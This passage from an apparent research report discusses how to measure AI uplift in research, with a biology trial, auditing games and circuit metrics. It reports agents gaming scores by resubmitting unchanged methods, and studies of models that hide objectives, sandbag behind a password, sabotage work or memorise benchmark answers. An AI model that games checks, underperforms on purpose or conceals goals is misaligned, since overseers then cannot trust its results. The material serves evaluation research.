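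In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%, so this run would count as unfinished if finishing meant matching the released model.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one lucky repeat reached the top three for its fault, but a human participant with a deadline and a bonus might also try resubmitting the same method.

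Sharing failed attempts may also have helped the agents. When those working on sycophancy couldn't see one another's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But there was only one run under each condition, and the agents had been sharing successes as well as failures, so the comparison can't show how much the failures contributed.

### Choosing the question

People chose the ten faults and selected and checked the benchmarks before Chen and colleagues' agents began work. The agents did about as well when they chose their own starting point as when they started from a human researcher's idea, in 30 runs of each kind. This suggests they didn't need help choosing a method, but it doesn't show that they could have chosen which faults to fix. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare faults may have no benchmark, which leaves such agents with nothing to optimise.

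AI may be much less useful for that part of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models worked alone, and a researcher might still benefit from a list of mediocre suggestions. But applying the pilot's 1.8x speedup to a whole project would be a mistake. If choosing the question takes 40% of the time and the newer model doesn't help with it, a 1.8x speedup on the rest makes the project only about 1.4 times as fast.

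A fixed score can also penalise good judgement. Suppose a participant in a trial like METR's realises in the first hour that the team could get the behaviour it wants by changing the model's instructions, without fine-tuning. This could be worth more than any improvement to the fine-tuning script, but it wouldn't raise the participant's score because the script would run no faster. Researchers could instead score the total cost of getting the desired behaviour and let participants choose the method. They would then have to compare solutions with different side effects, and participants would still be working towards a behaviour someone else had chosen.

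A trial could test more directly how well participants choose research questions by offering them ten projects that other researchers have completed but not published. Judges would first rate the value of each project's results, and participants would then have an hour, with or without AI, to pick the best three. This would give a clear score for choosing from a list, which is probably easier than thinking of a new question.

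## Step-by-step milestones in a laboratory trial

Few research tasks have a score that a computer can check after every change, and many projects are still unfinished when a trial ends. Researchers can learn something from unfinished work by checking *milestones*, intermediate results defined before the work begins. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, used milestones in a trial between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

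The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a low-risk virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

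A task ended when a participant's sample met a numerical standard. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both arms, so the staff who tested them did not know which arm each sample came from. The preregistered main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four.

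### Nine finishers

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and its main comparison depends on the nine people who finished. Two more finishers in the AI arm would have given that arm the higher completion rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

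Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chances of success multiply when a participant must succeed at every task. If half the participants succeed at each of three unrelated tasks, only one in eight succeeds at all three. A yes-or-no outcome provides less information when success is rare, because each participant's contribution to an estimate of the odds ratio is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share who succeed. That is 0.25 when half succeed and about 0.056 when 6% do. A trial with 6% completion therefore needs about 4.4 times as many people as one with 50% completion to reach the same precision, or roughly 680 instead of 153.

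Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. Others also underestimated the difficulty. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it, and the virologists among them expected 30% and 40%. Expert forecasts of how many people will reach an endpoint are evidently a poor substitute for a large pilot.

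The final endpoint still rules out a large absolute effect. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, which excludes the 15-point gain in the median forecasts. This result is useful to someone asking whether AI lets many more novices make a virus, but not to a laboratory manager who wants to know whether AI makes the work somewhat easier.

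### Results short of the finish

The single tasks and their milestones give a more favourable picture of AI.

| Task | Success with AI | Success without | Milestone with AI | Milestone without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 75% | 64% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 29% | 24% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
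| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 18% | 9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant among all 153 participants. Cell culture comes closest, with a P value of 0.059 for success. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at it with AI and 63% without, and P falls to 0.025. But attendance is something that happens after random assignment, so dropping the other 25 people could unbalance the arms. (The losses were at least even, at 13 with AI and 12 without.)

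Apart from the warm-up, cell culture was the only task that more than half of each arm finished, so it is the only one with a median time for both arms. The median was 31 days with AI and 45 without, which makes the AI arm about 1.5 times as fast in calendar time. Participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so Hong and colleagues treat this difference as a sign of how efficiently people managed the whole workflow, not of their speed at cell culture.

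### Scoring the furthest step

Most milestones came late in a task, so they couldn't distinguish people who had made progress from people who had barely begun. Hong and colleagues therefore split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and requesting the correct materials. The completion rate was higher in the AI arm for 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because someone who reaches step 5 has usually completed steps 1 to 4, and the same people attempted all four tasks.

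*Ordinal regression* avoids counting the same progress repeatedly. Each participant gets one score per task, the furthest step they completed, and the model compares the arms at every step at once:

log [P(Y ≥ k) / P(Y < k)] = cₖ + β·AI

Y is the furthest step a person reaches, AI is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the rest, and cₖ reflects how hard step k is to reach. The odds ratio exp(β) is the odds of reaching any given step with AI divided by the odds without it.

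Suppose 100 people without AI attempt a three-step task, and 60 reach the first step, 30 the second and 5 the third. If AI doubles the odds of reaching each step, about 75, 46 and 10 out of 100 people with AI will reach them. A gap as large as the one at the third step, 5 against 10, would arise by chance about one time in five or six, so a trial that recorded only whether people finished the task would probably miss the effect. A gap as large as the one at the first step, 60 against 75, would arise by chance about one time in forty.

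For the four tasks in the trial, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%. These are the probabilities of any benefit, however small. Even for the task at 81%, there was nearly a one-in-five chance that AI made no difference or held people back.

The model works only if the steps come in a fixed order, so that a person at step 4 is further along than a person at step 3. Unlike averaging the step numbers, it doesn't require the steps to be equally hard or equally far apart. But it assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step. Suppose that in the invented example AI helps only with the first two steps, so that 75, 46 and 5 people reach the three steps. The model would still estimate an odds ratio of about 1.9, even though no more people finished with AI than without it.

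Something similar happened in molecular cloning, where the AI arm led at every step except the last. With AI, 22 people reached the milestone and 12 of them finished, compared with 18 and 14 without AI. A trial that ended at the milestone would therefore have favored AI, even though fewer people finished with it. The numbers are small enough that this could be due to chance, and the extra people who reached the milestone with AI may have been less skilled. Still, a milestone can substitute for completion only if reaching it improves a person's chance of finishing equally in both arms.

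### Planned and unplanned analyses

Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome and the milestones before participants began. They registered the full statistical plan after the trial had started but before they knew who had used AI. It covered success at each task and, as exploratory outcomes, the time to success. It replaced the original statistical test with one better suited to rare outcomes. After the trial, they cut the standard for success in virus production to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received so little material to work with. They made both changes without knowing who had used AI, so they could not have chosen them to favour it.

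After seeing the results, the researchers added a model that pools all five tasks. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate points the other way because the model also uses results from the individual tasks, where the AI arm mostly did better. This is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but it makes the estimate depend less on how many participants finished all three core tasks.

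Hong and colleagues call the analysis of steps exploratory. It was not among their planned estimands, and they justify it by the low completion rates and the late milestones. Someone else might have divided the tasks into 12 steps or 40. The 81–96% figures are only modest evidence that AI helped in this trial, but they are a good reason to plan such an analysis in the next.

### Choosing milestones for research

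An established laboratory protocol already lists its steps, but someone planning a new investigation has to guess them. A member of the trial team similarly wrote in a METR post that success is harder to define for novel research than for established protocols.

A milestone in a research trial should be something another person can check. In Active Site's analysis, the first step of all four tasks was the participant's own report of having started. Participants with AI may have been more willing to say they had started, which would explain part of the AI arm's lead. Refitting the model without that step would show how much.

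Researchers also need to fix the milestones before random assignment, just as they would preregister the rule for stopping an experiment.

The hardest condition to meet is that every reasonable route to the answer passes through the milestone. The virus production milestone didn't meet this condition. With AI, 14 people met the final standard but only 10 met the milestone, so at least four finished without meeting it, probably because the researchers lowered the final standard but not the milestone. In the refusal investigation, "identify the internal pattern that causes the refusals" would be a bad milestone, because a separate filter might be causing them. "Collect 50 questions that the model reliably refuses and 50 near-copies that it answers" is much safer, because investigating almost any explanation would require them.

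### How AI can break a milestone

AI can make a step unnecessary. Suppose the milestones are the two sets of questions, then a written hypothesis, then a change to the model that stops the refusals. An agent might try 200 changes overnight and find one that works before anyone has written a hypothesis. Scoring the furthest step reached gives the investigator full credit, while counting completed steps penalises the investigator for skipping the hypothesis. Full credit seems right if the team only wants the refusals to stop.

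Counting the task as complete would be wrong if the agent had skipped the near-copies, because the change might have made the model answer everything, including questions it should refuse, and nobody would have checked. The protocol should therefore mark which steps are part of the evidence and require them even when the agent reaches the final result without them.

AI can also lead people to attempt a step sooner without helping them get it right. In the cloning task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the participants' transcripts, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) also found frequent incorrect advice. If any request had counted as the milestone,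 the trial would have recorded faster progress that brought people no closer to finishing.

Written work is even easier to produce. If an investigator needs six hours to write a plausible hypothesis and AI drafts one in ten minutes, the speedup to "hypothesis written" is 36x, even if the draft is useless. A better milestone would require the hypothesis to predict whether the model will refuse each of ten new questions, and to be right for at least eight.

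Even that test can fail when guesses take little effort. If the model refuses half the questions, a worthless hypothesis has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right. An investigator who submits twenty unrelated worthless hypotheses has about a two-in-three chance that at least one passes. Requiring the same hypothesis to pass again on ten more questions cuts that chance to about 6%. Active Site also allowed unlimited attempts, but a physical sample is much harder to get right by guessing. Where no such test exists, blinded judges can rate each stage of the work.

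### What practitioners advise

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. Several of them favoured measuring sub-tasks, because this can yield useful information even when few people complete a complex task. One recommended using several measures to capture different aspects of performance. These interviews aren't fully independent support for Active Site's approach, since two of the interview study's authors also worked on the trial.

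The practitioners also worried about measuring the wrong thing. Researchers usually have to restrict a study to a few routes through a problem, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Another, who was designing a cybersecurity study, questioned the value of testing an unrealistic task: "who cares about the uplift that's given?" One suggestion was to ask domain experts before the study starts how well its measures stand in for the real outcome.

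A research trial could choose its milestones by asking ten investigators who won't take part to outline separately how they would reach the answer, then keeping only the milestones that appear in all ten outlines. Several of the ten should base their plans on using AI agents, because their outlines are the most likely to leave out a step that everyone else considers essential.

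## An interpretability investigation with a known answer

An interpretability investigation looks inside a model to explain its behaviour. It usually has no known answer, but researchers can create one by training a model to behave oddly and asking other people to find out what it does. They call this an *auditing game*. In the best-known one, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have the objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it.

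A trial of AI assistance could give half the teams an AI system and measure how long each team takes to name the objective. Every team would be looking for the same objective, and the organisers could check an answer as soon as it arrived.

### Rules for an auditing game

A trial would need more detailed rules than "find the objective". Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set out a fuller set in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging is when a model performs worse on a test than it could. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of similar size had to work out which ones, using the models, their test results and a weaker model it knew was benign. In the first phase, the blue team had up to 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internals. In the second,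 it had up to 80 more person-hours and could also train the models.

To win, the blue team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for every guilty model and at 50% or less for every benign one. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. In the first phase, the blue team accused all three benign models and classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin would have got 2.5 right on average.

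This is a good success rule for a trial because it penalises false accusations and requires evidence. But it doesn't measure speedup here, because the blue team submitted its answers at the end of each phase. A trial could let teams submit as soon as they were ready. It would have to limit the number of submissions, because five models that are each guilty or benign allow only 32 possible answers, and an AI agent could try them all quickly.

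The trial must also decide whose time counts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe an easier game with two benign models and three that sabotaged Anthropic's work without trying to hide it. One researcher classified all five correctly within a two-hour limit, but the limit seems to cover only the researcher's part. Before that, an automated agent had run about 2,100 test conversations. The agent's report and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations the agent had scored as most worrying, so neither the researcher's time nor the agent's covers the whole audit.

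People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives this as a reason for using AI agents as players, since researchers can restart an agent from the same point as often as they like. A trial with human players needs a supply of different models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models covering 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appears in four models trained in different ways. A participant could look for one behaviour with AI and another without it.

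Sheshadri and colleagues tested their models with an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then listed ten predictions. It succeeded if another model judged at least one of them to be right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. This rule is generous, since ten independent guesses with a 5% chance each would include a right one 40% of the time. A trial of AI assistance should probably accept only one answer.

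Running many agents has a similar effect. On the Marks game, Anthropic's investigator agent succeeded 13% of the time alone and 42% when another process pooled the findings of many parallel runs. This is a real improvement, but a trial that reported only clock time would leave out the computation used by the extra runs.

### What a planted answer leaves out

The way researchers plant a behaviour affects how hard it is to find. In AuditBench, agents succeeded 51% of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing. They succeeded 22% of the time on models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. Tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easier group but lowered it by about 4 percentage points in the harder group. The same tools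 could therefore appear to help or hinder investigators, depending on which models a trial used.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether some training methods make a planted behaviour easier to detect only because the models show it more often. They planted three behaviours using seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The difficulty of detection still differed greatly between methods. Behaviours mixed into a model's original training were often harder to detect than those added afterwards, which is the usual method. A trial should therefore use several training methods, balance them across the arms, and report the results for each one.

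Even a well-planted behaviour removes part of an investigator's job, because players in most games know there is something to find and can keep looking until they find it. At work, an investigator who has found nothing after a week has to decide whether to continue, and one who has found something odd has to decide whether it matters. In a game, a real discovery can also count as wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models have quirks nobody planted, and an investigator who reported one would get no credit.

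*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that planted behaviours may be a poor guide to natural ones. The researchers searched models' responses to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

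They then had an AI predict which edits would change a model's behaviour, both with and without tools that read the model's internals. None of the three tools helped, although all three had helped investigators in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept active inside the model even though nothing in the prompt relates to it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, where it doesn't stand out. A speedup measured in an auditing game may therefore overstate the speedup in ordinary investigations, at least when the AI system relies on tools like these.

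Planting a behaviour also provides a known answer only about what the model does. The people who trained the model generally don't know which of its parts produce the behaviour, and that is often what interpretability researchers want to find out.

### Testing a circuit

A *circuit* is researchers' term for an account of the parts of a model that produce one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for one in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 of its 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

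They tested the circuit by disabling other heads, replacing each one's output with its average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They measured performance as F, the average difference between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. F(M) is the performance of the whole model, and F(C) is the performance of the circuit with all other heads disabled.

A circuit has *faithfulness* if it performs about as well as the whole model, so that this gap is small:

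|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46. F(M) was 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

An investigator who stopped as soon as faithfulness was high enough could stop too early. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out several groups of heads, and its gap was only 0.1. It was better by this measure, but it omitted backup heads that take over when the main copying heads stop working. When the researchers disabled all the main copying heads, the model's performance fell by only 5%.

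*Completeness* is meant to catch such omissions. Let K be any set of heads in the circuit, and C \ K the circuit without them. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, removing K should affect the circuit and the model equally, so this gap should be small for every K:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they removed heads at random or by function. But when they chose heads one at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as F(M), so by this standard the investigation was unfinished when they published it.

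Completeness is also a risky endpoint for a trial of AI. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so investigators can test only some of them, and the result depends on how thoroughly they search. Someone with an AI agent might run a long search and find a large gap, while someone without an agent tries a few subsets, finds no gap and declares the circuit complete. The trial would then record the more careful investigator as slower. To avoid this, the trial's staff could run the same search on every submitted circuit.

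*Minimality* requires every head to matter. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

Every head in the circuit passed, but some changed performance by only about 1% of F(M). Passing also doesn't rule out a smaller circuit that is still faithful. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) checked every subset of each of seven circuits for the same kind of sentence, and five of the seven had a smaller subset that was still faithful. An endpoint still needs some limit on size, because the whole model is perfectly faithful and complete but explains nothing.

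Faithfulness and completeness don't have fixed definitions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures completeness by disabling the circuit and checking how much performance remains. On that scale, a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a protocol that just requires "high completeness" could reward bad circuits.

### The score depends on how parts are disabled

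Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested Wang and colleagues' circuit with small changes to the method. They replaced a head's output with its output on one other sentence instead of an average, disabled the connections between heads instead of whole heads, or disabled heads at every word instead of only at the words the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. Scores also varied widely between sentences under a single method, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be 87% even when the circuit fails to explain many sentences.

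Some of this variation arises because the methods test different claims. Setting a head's output to zero removes all the information it carries, including the fact that a name should come next. Replacing the output with its average over similar sentences keeps what those sentences have in common, so this method tests only whether the circuit explains how the model picks the name. Setting the output to zero also tests whether the circuit explains how the model knows to produce a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be called the best one for a task until researchers specify the method.

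Newer work has the same problem. When *Circuit Condensation* replaced outputs with averages instead of outputs from another prompt, two of its circuits scored 0.00, while another, for the same task in a different model, still scored 0.92. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that one condition of causal scrubbing, a stricter test, was much harder to satisfy than replacement with averages.

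Trial organisers should therefore choose the method before anyone starts, and preferably require a circuit to pass under two methods. Otherwise an AI agent could try every combination overnight and report the one that gives 95%.

The agent could also try thousands of circuits, which calls for a different safeguard. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beats all 100. That is a useful minimum, but a circuit chosen by a search should easily beat random sets. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes a more demanding comparison by repeating the whole search after swapping labels within pairs of examples. This shows how good a result the search can produce by chance.

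Using published circuits as answer keys would avoid these scores, but the AI may have memorised the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explain the parts of circuits that human researchers had already described. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the papers. In a trial, recalling a published answer would look like a very large speedup. The answer key can also be wrong or incomplete. One paper labelled a head as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues checked 150 varied examples and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

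### Predicting new interventions

An investigation could instead end when its explanation correctly predicts the results of untried interventions. Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating both names would confuse the model, because their circuit finds the right name by detecting the repeated name and choosing the other. When they added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause.

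Researchers who test an explanation by its predictions need to state in advance which prompts it should cover. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models learn made-up labels from examples in a prompt. They wrote a formula for how strongly certain attention heads attend to the relevant examples, and fitted its constants on prompts with twelve examples. The formula then correctly predicted what happened in prompts with one example per label, but it failed on longer prompts. Whether the investigation was finished depends on which prompts the researchers set out to explain. If they decide this only after seeing the results, they can always choose a range in which the explanation works.

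People may also predict correctly without relying much on the explanation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found their confusing sentences without knowing the circuit. Suppose a test has 20 yes-or-no questions about whether an intervention will change the model's behaviour, and the answer is yes for half of them. Someone guessing at random has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right, but the chance rises to 12% for someone whose common sense is right 65% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this by comparing every predictor that had a tool with one that saw only the conversation.

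They also discarded edits with ambiguous effects. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15. Excluding the edits in between prevents small random differences from determining whether a prediction is right.

In a trial, the investigator has the model and could run each test intervention, so the staff have to keep the interventions hidden until the investigator submits a written explanation. A colleague who hasn't worked on the problem should then make the predictions from that text, because the investigator might rely on things they remember but didn't write down. The choice of colleague also matters, since when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that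 were often wrong.

### Counting a finding of nothing

Sometimes an investigation should conclude that there is nothing to find. If every model in an auditing game has a planted behaviour, no participant can correctly reach that conclusion, and participants soon learn not to try. Taylor's and Treutlein's games both included benign models for this reason. But their standard for clearing a model was low, and few safety teams would close a real investigation on that basis. Taylor and colleagues accepted any credence up to 50%, and the auditor in Treutlein's game put the chance of sabotage below 50% for both benign models while still seeing some warning signs.

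How much a failed search proves depends on how often it would have succeeded. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the behaviour exists, and d the chance that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that it exists is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose p is 50%. If d is 58%, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, finding nothing lowers the chance to 30%. If d is 22%, the average for AuditBench's hardest models, finding nothing lowers it only to 44%. The chance falls to about 5% only if the search finds 95% of such behaviours. Investigators can estimate d by running the same search on models with planted behaviours, but the estimate will be too high if natural behaviours are harder to find than planted ones.

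Karvonen and colleagues' null result deserves to count as finished work. They found no benefit from the three tools on two models, then repeated the test with predictors from two other companies and different settings. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool. Finally, they checked that the tools' output changed the predictor's answers, which rules out that the predictor had ignored it. The tools may still be useful for other purposes, but anyone who still expects them to help on this task needs a specific reason.

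A trial that accepts null results without evidence like this will favour whichever arm gives up sooner. Suppose each arm investigates ten similar questions, and in both arms a null result takes 10 hours and an explanation takes 30. Investigators without AI report two null results and eight explanations, an average of 26 hours per question. Investigators with AI report six null results and four explanations, an average of 18 hours. The speedup appears to be 1.4x, although AI didn't help investigators reach either kind of answer faster. Since the questions were similar, the investigators with AI probably missed some causes that the others found. Excluding null results would remove this false speedup but would give no credit for correctly finding nothing, so the trial should count them and report them separately.

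### A specimen endpoint

A protocol for the investigation into refused dosage questions might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and a pilot should adjust them.

| Part of the protocol | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Which attention heads, if any, cause this model to refuse harmless questions about medicine doses? |
| Required evidence | A set of at most 30 heads. Disabling them, by each of two methods named in advance, cuts refusals from at least 90% to at most 20% on 50 new questions. The model still refuses at least 45 of 50 requests that it should refuse. |
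| Held-out test | Using only a one-page explanation, a colleague correctly predicts the results of at least 16 of 20 sealed interventions. |
| Time limit | 40 hours of active human time, with at most two submissions. |
| Null result | "No such set found" counts as finished if the same search identifies the responsible heads in at least 19 of 20 test models. |

Timing stops when the investigator makes the submission that passes, even if the staff need another week to check it. An investigator who fails twice or runs out of time hasn't finished. The staff log the agents' running time separately. If the refusals turn out to come from a separate filter, the trial's rule for false premises applies.

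Half of the sealed interventions edit the prompt. The rest alter the model's internals, for example by copying the activity of one layer from a question the model answers into one it refuses. Before the trial, the staff test a larger set of interventions on people who haven't seen any explanation, and keep the ones on which those people do no better than chance. A second submission gets 20 new interventions, so someone who guesses both times has about a 1% chance of passing this part.

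To test a null result, the staff need models with a cause in a known place. They could make each one by copying the model and training only a few chosen heads until the copy refuses questions on some other topic. They then run the investigator's search on all 20 copies, so the investigator has to submit it as code or as instructions that someone else can follow. This takes a lot of work, but the staff can use the same copies for every participant.

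Finding the heads in 19 of 20 copies is compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. At that rate, a search that finds nothing would lower the probability that such heads exist from 50% to 20%, rather than to the 5% implied by a 95% success rate. It would also provide little evidence against a refusal that depends on hundreds of heads, each with a small effect. A report of the null result should therefore state what kind of cause the search could have found, so that a colleague who suspects a different kind knows that nobody has looked for it.

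## When a new evaluation is ready to use

People keep using an evaluation after its builder has stopped work on it, so its faults can surface months or years later. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI models fix bugs in real software. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after a large human check, and in February 2026 announced that the test no longer measured progress among the best models.

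### Tasks, environment, scoring and human reference

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on an issue that someone had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It works in an *environment*, here a container holding the software the project needs to run.

To score the model's change, a computer runs two sets of tests that the model never sees, and the change has to pass both. One set failed before the original developer's fix and passed afterwards. The other set passed both before and after the fix, and checks that the model's change hasn't broken something else.

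The *human reference results*, which show how people do on the same tasks, are the weakest part. Annotators only estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each fix. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites a METR check in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes. Four issues are too few to show how far off the estimates are overall, and the engineers may have been slower because they didn't know the projects.

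### The check before release

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. Any single rating of 2 or more removed the problem. One problem's tests required the exact wording of a warning message, which the project's developers had settled in a discussion that the model couldn't see.

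This process removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI picked the 500 from the rest. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the old benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so easier problems don't fully explain the increase.

Even a strict review can leave many flawed problems in place when most of the original problems are flawed. Suppose 1,240 of the 1,699 problems were flawed and the reviewers caught 1,161 of them (94%) without rejecting any sound ones. That would match the share they actually removed, but 79 of the 538 remaining problems (15%) would still be flawed.

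### What OpenAI found in 2026

The true figure may be close to that. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
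| Tests check for features that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so the tests crash on a correct fix that uses another name. Another problem came from a pull request that fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

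The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16.4% of the 500, since nobody audited the other 362. The audit was also likely to miss tests so lax that a wrong fix passes, because a problem with such tests looks solved and doesn't enter the sample.

Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5–10%, after judging 14 of 40 very hard problems invalid. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labelled the benchmark "Flawed" but still quoted that older estimate. OpenAI's count is hard to reconcile with the estimate unless the two groups of reviewers used very different standards.

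OpenAI also found that models' training data included some of the problems. It used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Google's model reproduced one fix when given only the problem's identification number.

The two faults are worse together. A test that requires a function name the description doesn't give is nearly impossible for a model that has only the description, but easy for one that has memorized the fix. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a top score of 97% in September 2026. If that covers all 500 problems, the model failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. It may have memorized the answers or become good at guessing what the tests required. The score alone can't show which, and neither is quite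 the skill that the benchmark was built to measure.

### Three places to stop the clock

In a trial of AI assistance, an evaluation could count as finished when *the code runs*, meaning that a model can attempt every task and receive a score. It could instead count as finished only when *the evaluation passes an audit*, in which people who didn't build it look for faulty tasks and scoring, or only when *the evaluation supports the conclusion* that someone wants to draw from it.

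| Defect | Earliest endpoint that should catch it |
|---|---|
| Missing software makes every solution fail | The code runs |
| Tests reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones | Passes an audit |
| Current models have already seen the answers | Passes an audit, if it includes a search for memorised answers |
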